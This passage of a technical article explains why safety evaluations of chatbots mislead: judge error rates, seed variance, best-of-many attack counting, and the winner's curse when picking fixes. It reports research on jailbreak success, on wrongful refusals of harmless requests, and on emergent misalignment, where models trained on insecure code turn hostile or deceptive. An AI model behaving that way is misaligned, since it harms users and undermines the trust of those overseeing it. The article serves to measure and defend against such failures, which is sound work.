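Judges tend to disagree mostly about borderline answers, which are also the most likely to change on a second attempt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmless prompts that models had refused once. Most of the refusals held, but a meaningful share did not. For one model, the estimated share ranged from 1.1 to 29.1 per cent, depending on how the researchers handled disagreements between the judges.

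Random mistakes by the judge average out over many answers, but a consistent bias doesn't. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had the same judge model label a fixed set of answers from six models under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. A developer that rewrites its judge's instructions in the same week as it ships a fix can't tell which of the two changed the score.

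A fix can also change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the expected measured rate, where α is the true attack success rate:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose α, the true share of unsafe answers, is 4 per cent, the TPR is 90 per cent and the FPR is 5 per cent. The measured failure rate is then 8.4 per cent, and more than half of the reported failures are false alarms. If a new system prompt makes refusals shorter and plainer, the FPR may fall to 1 per cent. The measured rate then falls to 4.6 per cent, and the developer reports that failures have nearly halved, although the model gives as many unsafe answers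 as before. More testing with the same judge wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the drop comes from the change in the FPR and not from chance.

Adversarial tests are especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful.

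### The choice of prompts

Wang calls the variation from testing one set of prompts instead of another "data noise", and the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt "prediction noise". The total variance is the sum of the two. A team that re-runs the same prompts ten times will see only the prediction noise, and may think its test is more precise than it is.

Small tests can be very imprecise. Wang gives the example of a coding benchmark with 164 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is about four percentage points. Two models' scores would have to differ by about 11 points before a standard test could rule out chance, if the comparison ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Matching the results question by question and averaging several answers to each would lower this threshold to between two and four points.

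The wording of a prompt also affects the result. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their 370 prompts in other forms. Of the prompts that had drawn safe answers in their original form, between 5 and 13 per cent drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the new forms. None of these failures had appeared when they re-ran the original wording.

### Re-running only the failures

After an incident, a developer may run its whole test suite, list the prompts that failed, apply a fix and re-run only those. This saves money, but if failures are partly random, the result will be misleading because some of those prompts would probably pass the second time even without the fix.

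Suppose the suite has 1,000 prompts. The model fails 1 per cent of the time on 950 of them and half the time on the other 50. The table shows what to expect, on average, from two runs of the unchanged model.

| Prompts | Chance of failing | Failures in the first run | Of those, pass in the second | Pass first, then fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
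| All 1,000 | 3.45% | 34.5 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The first run produces about 34 failures. If the developer re-runs only the prompts that failed, about 63 per cent of them will pass, and the fix will seem to have worked on them even though it had no effect. A second run of the whole suite would still produce about 34 failures, because about 22 prompts that passed the first time would now fail. The developer would miss these new failures because it didn't re-run those prompts.

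The forecast formula gives the same answer. With one attempt per prompt, each prompt's observed failure rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. The variance is 0.0114 for the true rates and 0.0333 for the observed rates, so reliability is 0.34. For a prompt that failed, the forecast is 3.45 per cent plus 0.34 of the gap between 3.45 and 100 per cent, or about 37 per cent. The expected fall is therefore about 63 percentage points.

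Further fixes can appear to work even if they do nothing. After a second ineffective fix, the developer re-runs the 12 or 13 prompts still on its list, and about half of them pass. After a third such fix, only about three of the original 34 failures are left. The developer could therefore close more than 90 per cent of its tickets without making the model any safer. Nearly all the remaining prompts will come from the 50 bad ones, so the procedure does find real weaknesses, but most of those 50 will have dropped off the list or never been on it.

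Real test results show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts, and a small minority accounted for most of the failures. Many prompts also fail only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 prompts when it answered each once at temperature zero. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each prompt, 74 per cent of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. In the imaginary suite, the share of prompts that fail at least once would rise from about 3 per cent in one run to 14 per cent in ten, which is close to how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves on *BLINDSPOT*.

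*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same basic model, in which each prompt has its own chance of failing and each answer is an independent trial. The paper treats independence as an approximation, because server conditions may affect several answers at once. If they do, a run can be worse than usual across many prompts, and the next run will tend to look like a recovery.

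### Movement between model versions

A fix often replaces one version of a model with another, and some of the change in individual results may be noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference between two scores. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

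Cacioli tested for reliable change on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3, its successor Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3 each answered every question ten times, all in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From the older version to the newer one, the average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Most questions (79 per cent for Llama and 72 per cent for Qwen) showed no reliable change, often because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The rest included both improvements and declines. For Qwen, 15.3 per cent of all questions reliably improved and 12.7 per cent reliably got worse, so the declines offset most of the improvements and left only a small overall gain.

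Comparing a single answer from each Llama version was a poor way to detect reliable changes between them. When each version answered once at temperature zero, 42 per cent of the 425 questions with a reliable change showed no change. The single answers showed 329 changes in total, a quarter of which were not reliable.

Scores on the questions at the extremes moved toward the middle. Of the questions Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20 per cent of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of those it had answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression, but argues that regression can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't depend on subject matter. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

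The reliability figures support that argument. Llama 3's reliability was 0.97, so if the same model had taken the test again, a question at 10 per cent would on average have risen by less than one point. Many of the actual changes were far larger, with a median of 50 points among the Llama questions that changed reliably. Most of this movement must come from differences between the versions, which retraining can produce by chance. It can still be regression to the mean, because the two versions' scores are imperfectly correlated. A new version that differs from the old one but is no better on average will tend to improve on the old version's worst questions and do worse on its best ones.

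There are reasons to treat the exact counts with caution. The analysis of extreme scores left out questions on which both versions scored 0 or both scored 100 per cent, which removed many of the extreme questions whose scores had not changed. The index also allows for the same amount of noise on every question, although noise is greatest for scores near 50 per cent. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and the index counts a difference of two as reliable. Cacioli reports that separate allowances for different levels of difficulty produced an even higher number of reliable changes. The Llama totals are also inconsistent, since the percentages for the full test imply 426 changed questions and those for the reduced set imply 591.

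### One attempt against the best of many

Two attack success rates can differ enormously because the testers counted success differently. Under a one-attempt rule, each prompt gets one answer, and the rate is the share of prompts whose answer is unsafe. Under a best-of-many rule, each prompt gets many answers and counts as a success for the attacker if any one of them is unsafe. If a prompt has a chance p of drawing an unsafe answer each time, its chance of doing so at least once in K attempts is

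1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had used that many. That study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack, which made 392 attempts per prompt, and 31 per cent for a rival attack, which it scored on a single answer. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that the first attack is better.

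Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave Llama 2 7B 160 plain prompts, with no attack technique added, and sampled 50 answers to each at a very high temperature. The judge rated at least one answer unsafe for 83 per cent of the prompts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88 per cent on the same model, though a different judge scored the answers.

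A developer can make the same mistake when it checks a fix. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often retry a prompt until something works, so their reported success rate may count a prompt as successful if any of many attempts worked. The engineer who checks the fix may try each prompt only once. On the 1,000-prompt suite, an unchanged model has a success rate of 43 per cent when each prompt gets 50 attempts and about 3.5 per cent when each gets one. A fix that did nothing would then appear to have removed more than nine tenths of the problem. A larger sample would make both rates more precise but would not make them comparable.

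Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. A before-and-after test therefore needs the same number of attempts per prompt, the same rule for combining their results, and a judge whose error rates the fix has not changed.

The right number of attempts per prompt depends on the threat. In experiments with two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-attempt failure rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one failure in 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of making the model fail, and repeated attempts made those failures more likely to appear. A developer that lowered the temperature after an incident might therefore see almost no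 change in the one-attempt rate, even though the model had become harder to break with repeated attempts.

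## What retraining changes by chance

When a developer adds a filter or rewrites a system prompt, the underlying model stays the same. Retraining replaces it with a new model, usually trained with a new random seed that changes its starting weights or the order of its training data. Testing one model many times averages out random variation in its answers, but not the effects of chance on its weights.

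Suppose a developer's training procedure produces models with an average true failure rate of 10 per cent, and the random seed alone makes that rate vary with a standard deviation of three points. One model fails on 150 of 1,000 prompts, or 15 per cent. About one model in 18 would score that badly. If the developer tests the same model again, its expected failure rate is 14.5 per cent, because most of the excess came from the seed and retesting doesn't change that. But if the developer adds safety examples that have no effect and retrains with a new seed, the expected rate is 10 per cent, a third lower than the first result. The new model has about a 94 per cent chance of scoring better than the old one did.

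A careful developer can still make this mistake if it runs the test twice before retraining, gets about 15 per cent both times, and concludes that luck had nothing to do with the result. The second test rules out an unlucky sample of answers, but chance in training may still have produced a worse model than the same process usually would.

### The difference between two trained models

Let σ²_seed be the variance of the true failure rates among models that differ only in their seed. Let σ²_sampling be the variance that one prompt contributes, and n the number of prompts. One model's observed rate then has a variance of σ²_seed + σ²_sampling/n. If the old and new models are independent draws, their variances add, and the variance of the difference between them is

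2(σ²_seed + σ²_sampling/n)

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, σ²_sampling is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The table compares retesting one model with testing two models trained by the same procedure, where the standard deviation across seeds is three percentage points.

| Prompts per test | Standard deviation of the difference, same model twice | Standard deviation of the difference, two trained models |
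|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 points |

Two equally good procedures will produce models that differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in three, and by more than 8.3 points about one time in 20, however many prompts the developer uses. An error bar that allows only for the number of prompts will be far too narrow. The formula applies only if nobody picked the old model because of its bad result. If somebody did, the average difference will be an improvement instead of zero.

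Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a more detailed version for small game-playing agents tested on a set of maps. For S training seeds, M maps and R attempts per map, the variance of the average score is

σ²_seed/S + σ²_seed×map/(S × M) + σ²_noise/(S × M × R)

The middle term covers variation from maps that suit one trained agent better than another, and the last term covers chance in each attempt. Running more attempts shrinks only the last term, using more maps shrinks the last two, and training with more seeds shrinks all three. Some maps are harder for every agent, but that difference in difficulty cancels out when both sides of a comparison use the same maps. For a chatbot, prompts take the place of maps.

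### Large seed effects

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a project in which seed noise exceeded test noise. They were fine-tuning language models (training existing models further on a smaller set of examples) to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, so they built five more sets of training data over several weeks. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a range of 7.7 points. Every effect of data or training method they had been interpreting was smaller than that range.

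If a developer had released the model that scored 68.7 and then retrained it with useless extra data, either of the other two seeds would have produced an improvement of more than seven points. This would have looked like a real gain because it exceeds the usual margin of error for the 1,000-question test, ±3.4 points.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the seed's effect. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The effect also differed between the measures Kirouane and Petrocheilos used. Across the runs, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent, while the typical length of the model's reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. None of these measures concerns safety.

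Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this damage varies with the random seed. They fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds fulfilled 73 and 82 per cent of the requests. A developer that replaced the second model with the first could report a nine-point improvement that came only from the change of seed.

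That gap is the widest among 40 combinations of model, data, training length and temperature, so a typical gap would be smaller. The widest gap also includes some sampling noise, because the models' output was partly random.

The random seed can determine whether a problem seems to exist. Training a model to write insecure code sometimes makes it hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed one with only a single seed.

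The significance threshold makes the two seeds' results look more contradictory than they were. On a ten-point alignment scale, training on insecure code lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 with the other, which was. But the seed also affected a proposed fix, stopping training early. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first of these runs would have stopped too late in the other.

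### Small seed effects

Much of the variation in scores between training runs can come from which examples the test happens to include. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage came almost entirely from the particular images in the first half.

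After removing this test noise, Jordan estimated that the true accuracy of the classifiers had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. If a chatbot behaved the same way, σ²_seed would be close to zero and a larger test would settle most questions. Jordan also proved that the variance of the scores on a finite test overstates, on average, the variance of the true rates, so the ranges that Fraser and Kirouane reported include some test noise. The correction is probably small for the Greek models. If ±3.4 points is a 95 per cent margin, removing that noise would lower the standard deviation from 4.4 points to about 4.0.

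Jordan found two exceptions to the small seed effects: unstable fine-tuning and test data unlike the training data. When BERT-large, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, its true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between seeds, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Classifiers trained on photographs varied by 0.03 points on new photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Attackers deliberately write prompts unlike those a model has learned to refuse, so adversarial tests may resemble the sketches more than the photographs.

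Some safety results are nonetheless fairly stable across seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. At matched points in training, the rates of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, while the rates of wrongful refusals of harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. The main changes in the training data had much larger effects than the seed. Two seeds can agree by luck, but these results suggest that a large fall in unsafe answers is easier to trust than a small change in wrongful refusals.

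Fraser and colleagues' scores varied, but fine-tuning on the human-written data made the models substantially more harmful with every seed they used. One run would have been enough to detect the damage, though not to measure it precisely.

### Which attacks still work on a new model

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 150 one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

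Chang and colleagues started with 25 collections of pretraining text, which they call data recipes. Each recipe had three base models with different pretraining seeds, and each base model went through the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A judge model labelled the refusals, and all other coherent answers counted as successful attacks.

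For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' attack success rates on individual prompts. To correct for sampling noise, they divided this correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. The table gives the averages.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Success of the first model's worst prompts on the second |
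|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% of the first model's rate |
| Pretraining run, same data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run changed the pattern of failures far more than a new post-training seed did, and also changing the pretraining text made little further difference. Reusing the pretraining seed did little to preserve the pattern. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and the resulting models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run, because tiny differences in the arithmetic had grown during training.

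The table's last column shows whether the tenth of the prompts that broke one model most often also broke another. With only 20 answers per prompt, some prompts would reach the worst tenth through a lucky run of successful attacks. Using the same answers to choose the prompts and to score the first model would have made its score too high, and an identical second model would then have looked safer. To avoid this regression to the mean, the prompts were chosen using half of the first model's answers, and the model was scored on the other half, which that luck did not affect.

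Even with a new pretraining run, the worst prompts worked about 93 per cent as often as before, so a new run alone would rarely explain a large fall across all of a model's worst prompts. The top of the ranking was much less stable. Some prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable pieces of jailbreak text. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67 per cent of pairs of models with different post-training seeds, but in only 27 per cent of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Several templates may work almost equally well, so a small change can put a different one first.

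Re-running only the old failures is misleading even when the model hasn't changed, and more so after a new pretraining run. In the study by Chang and colleagues, about 700 of the prompts made a typical model fail at least nine times in ten. After a new pretraining run on the same text, about 270 of these fell below that threshold and about 270 others rose above it. Some of this movement was sampling noise near the threshold, since changing only the post-training seed moved about 170 prompts each way.

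### Filters, post-training and new base models

Chang and colleagues also estimated how much each stage of training affects a model's average attack success rate. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models, the base model within each recipe for 32 per cent, and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. The last two shares, about half of the variance, came from chance in training. All three shares are uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for the data recipe is 12 to 70 per cent. They also depend on which model judges the answers. With a different judge, they were 23, 49 and 28 per cent, in the same order.

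The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between base models, 2.1 between post-training seeds, and only 0.15 from sampling noise. These figures let us estimate what an inert fix of each kind would do. Suppose a model's attack success rate is six points above the average for its data recipe.

| Inert fix | Luck that the fix redraws | Expected fall | Standard deviation of the change for models not chosen by result |
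|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or system prompt | Sampling only | Less than 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| New post-training, same base model | Post-training and sampling | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| New base model and post-training | All of it | 6.0 points | 4.9 points |

Adding a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so enough testing will show whether the filter works. But if the filter is a trained model, retraining it introduces a new random seed. New post-training replaces only the chance effects of that stage, so any bad luck from the base model remains. If the developer instead continues training the faulty model, some of its bad luck from post-training may also remain, and the expected fall in failures would be smaller. A new base model removes all of the old model's bad luck, but the developer also needs to search for new weaknesses.

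Keeping the same post-training seed reduces chance variation between runs if nothing else changes. When Chang and colleagues repeated one post-training run with the same seeds, refusal rates on their seven groups of prompts changed by at most 1.6 points. Using new seeds for only the last stage changed the rates by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the group. But a developer that adds safety examples also changes the data used at each training step, so the old seed no longer reproduces the old run. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights can produce the full variation between runs, although this depended on the length of training.

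Changing the safety data can have a much larger effect than these chance variations. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in one data recipe with the same number from other public sources. The average attack success rate fell from 49 to 25 per cent, about eight times the 3.0-point standard deviation for a new post-training seed. The pattern of failures also changed, with a correlation of only 0.558 between models that shared a base model but were trained on different safety data. A developer can therefore attribute a 24-point fall to the data with some confidence, but a three-point fall could easily come from the seed.

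The figures in points come from small models with one post-training procedure, and the judge counted too many attacks as successful. Human annotators agreed with only about 53 per cent of its "not a refusal" labels in a sample from all 25 recipes. Larger models may vary more or less, so a developer needs an estimate from its own training procedure.

### How many models a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds needed on each side of a comparison. To detect a true difference of Δ with 90 per cent probability, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about

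2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

trained models per side, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 models per side and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either. For a procedure with a seed standard deviation of three points, a three-point improvement would take about 21.

Detecting a difference takes more seeds if the developer records only whether each model passed or failed. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that about ten seeds per design would detect a ten-point gap in success rates. Detecting the same gap would take about 100 seeds if each agent were simply marked as having learned the task or not, because 76 per cent of the variance in that verdict was evaluation noise. A developer that records only whether a retrained model "fixed" an incident will lose information in the same way.

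It also matters which stage of training the developer repeats. With B base models and P post-training runs on each, Chang and colleagues give the variance of the average as

σ²_base/B + σ²_post/(B × P)

With one model, the standard error is 3.4 points. Four post-training runs on a single base model lower it only to 2.9, because they all share the chance effects of that model's pretraining, while three base models with one run each lower it to 2.0. But repeating pretraining takes much more compute. For these models, pretraining took about 745 GPU-hours and post-training about 30. A developer that plans to keep its base model can use its compute for post-training runs, because the chance effects of pretraining are the same before and after the fix.

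In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained ten models that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in the order of their data, and compared the variation between these models with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks with more variation between models also tended to have more between checkpoints, with R² values (the share of variance that one measure explains in another) of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer could therefore save compute by testing the last few checkpoints of an existing run and treating a failure rate that jumps between them as a warning that a new seed might change it too. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the developer would still need a few retrained models to find out whether the pattern holds for refusals.

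## Choosing the best of several candidate fixes

After an incident, a developer will often try several fixes, such as four drafts of a new system prompt or a handful of retrained models, and release the one that scores best. Luck then probably inflates the measured gain in two ways. The old system was chosen as the baseline because it did badly, so it probably looks worse than it was, and the best score among several candidates probably overstates how good the new system is.

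The chatbot in this example fails on an average of eight requests in 200, and its developer steps in whenever the weekly count reaches 12. The counts in those weeks average 13. The developer then writes four system prompts, none of which has any effect, and tests each on 200 fresh requests. Each prompt averages eight failures, but the lowest of the four counts averages 5.3. The developer sees a fall of about 60 per cent, while a single ineffective prompt would have shown a fall of just under 40 per cent. After the release, failures return to an average of eight, and the team may conclude that users have found a way around the new prompt.

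### How far the winner overstates its gain

The winner's curse is the overstatement that results when people pick the best of several options by score and then report that same score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, notes that researchers have measured it in different ways. Some compare the winner's score with the winner's own true average, and others compare it with the true average of whichever option is really best. A developer about to release a fix needs the first comparison, between the fix's score and its own true rate.

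Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. They consider K candidate changes to a system, each compared with the current version on the same test items. A candidate's measured gain is its true gain, plus an error of its own, plus an error c that all the candidates share because they face the same current version and the same items. On average, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by

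(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

Here κ (kappa) is the expected value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of the variance in those gains that comes from true differences. This is the reliability ρ, applied to candidate fixes instead of harm categories. The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is σ × κ, and a share 1 − h² of that lead is luck, as in the retest formula.

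E[c] is the average of the shared error. It is zero if the developer tests the current version again alongside the candidates. If the developer uses the incident as the baseline instead, E[c] is the expected contribution of bad luck to the incident result, (1 − ρ)(x − μ), and the formula then accounts for error in both the baseline and the chosen candidate's result.

Suppose the true failure rates of four candidate prompts have a standard deviation of one point, and testing each prompt on 200 requests adds noise with a standard deviation of two points. Then σ is 2.24 points and h² is 0.2. On average, the winner will appear 2.3 points better than the average candidate, but only about half a point of this is real. The table shows what happens if the developer adds candidates or tests each one more thoroughly.

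| Candidates | Requests per candidate | Winner's measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 200 | 3.9 points | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 800 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

Testing 16 candidates on 200 requests each takes as many tests as testing 4 candidates on 800 each. The real benefit of the chosen fix is almost the same, but the overstatement of that benefit is more than four times as large with 16 candidates.

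The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the developer releases it. Developers usually release a fix only if it scores better than the current version, which makes the overstatement worse when most candidates do harm. For example, if a candidate is truly two points worse than the current version and the test's noise is also two points, the candidate will score better than the current version about one time in six. When it does, it will appear about one point better on average, so its measured gain will be three points too high.

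### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a "selection set" of test items, which was the same in every round. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC) and messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They also scored the instructions on 600 items that were not used for selection.

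In the main study, which was planned in writing beforehand, the final instruction's score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. On Banking77, in loops with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

Some of the gains were real. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and held-out accuracy on TREC rose by 14 to 24 points. Later rewrites were mostly harmful. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39 per cent of candidates improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

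A released chatbot is more like a system that someone has already tuned, and in tests of such systems almost none of the reported gain was real. When Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts, gave similar results when it started from its own best program. With 16 items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

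### Reusing one test for round after round of fixes

A safety team that runs the same test suite after every incident is also reusing a selection set. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth. The inflation grew more slowly in later rounds, possibly because a version that won by luck is hard to beat on the same items, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in may block harmful changes, but it may also block good ones, and their data do not show which effect is larger. Drawing a new selection set every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

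Statisticians have long warned that people who repeatedly adjust a system in response to one test will fit it to chance features of that test, even unintentionally. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that the damage is often smaller in practice than the theoretical worst case. One reason, given in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make very similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. Another common explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection is limited when a benchmark scores several criteria at once, as most safety suites do, because the number of test items needed for safe reuse can then grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

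A test built from a system's past mistakes favours any replacement, just as re-running only the failed prompts does. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial safety filter updated over several rounds. Six of its nine test sets consist mainly of harmful requests that the filter had let through and harmless ones that it had blocked, so the original filter was bound to score badly on them. The other three sets come from published attacks, and the developers used them to check that the gains were not limited to the company's own traffic.

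The usual safeguard is a held-out set, meaning test items that nobody has used to notice the problem, design the fix or choose among fixes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a patch for models that have lost some of their safety training, followed this practice in part. It used about 60 per cent of each benchmark's prompts to fit the patch and the remaining 40 per cent for the main scores. Both groups came from the same benchmarks, so the scores show how the patch handles more prompts of a familiar kind, and results could differ for a new kind of attack.

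### Stricter rules and fresh items

Hu and Tang compared simple acceptance, which takes any improvement, with three rules that demand stronger evidence to avoid the winner's curse. None of the three did better over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower in held-out accuracy than simple acceptance. A threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points lower. Either difference could be due to chance. On TREC, a conventional significance test ended 7 points lower for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, because it rejected nearly every change.

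The stricter rules look better if the aim is to avoid harm. Across the four settings, 69 changes passed simple acceptance with 16 items, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. Confirmation on the other half passed 31 changes, five of them harmful, and the significance test passed three, none of them harmful. In a loop that seeks accuracy, missing an improvement is as bad as accepting a harmful change of the same size, but a developer repairing a safety problem may reasonably consider the harmful change worse.

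Fresh items improved the reporting of the gain more than the rules improved the gain itself. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had not used for selection. Loops with 16 selection items had overstated their gains by an average of 10.8 points, and the fresh items removed this bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so one check could still easily show a large gain where there was none, or miss a real one. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

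These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with fixed answers, and every change was a rewritten instruction. We therefore can't infer much about attack success rates from the number of points by which the loops overstated their gains, and safety fixes may do harm more or less often than these rewrites did. But picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to overstate its gain for the same reason whether the score counts correct answers or refusals.

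If a chatbot fails on 4 per cent of requests, a safety test with 64 fresh prompts will produce two or three failures, far too few to show whether a fix has halved the rate. To detect a fix that halves the rate four times out of five, a test would need about 1,100 prompts for each version. Picking the fix with the best score also favours fixes whose unsafe answers the judge tends to miss.

### Correcting the winner's score

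A developer with a fixed shortlist and a pool of unused test items can choose the winner on half the pool and score it on the other half. The result depends on which items land in each half, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeat the split ten times and average the results. Their method, SIREN, also replaces the single winner with a weighted mixture of the candidates. In each split, it uses one half to give higher-scoring candidates more weight, then applies those weights to the candidates' scores on the other half.

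SIREN was tested in a simulation where every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6 per cent. On 500 items, the best score among three candidates was 1.5 points too high on average, and the best among 50 was 4.0 points too high. SIREN's average error stayed within 0.4 points. When two equally good systems were compared, one by its best score from 50 candidates and the other by its best from three, the first came out ahead 94 per cent of the time. A comparison between two safety teams could go wrong in the same way if one had tried more fixes.

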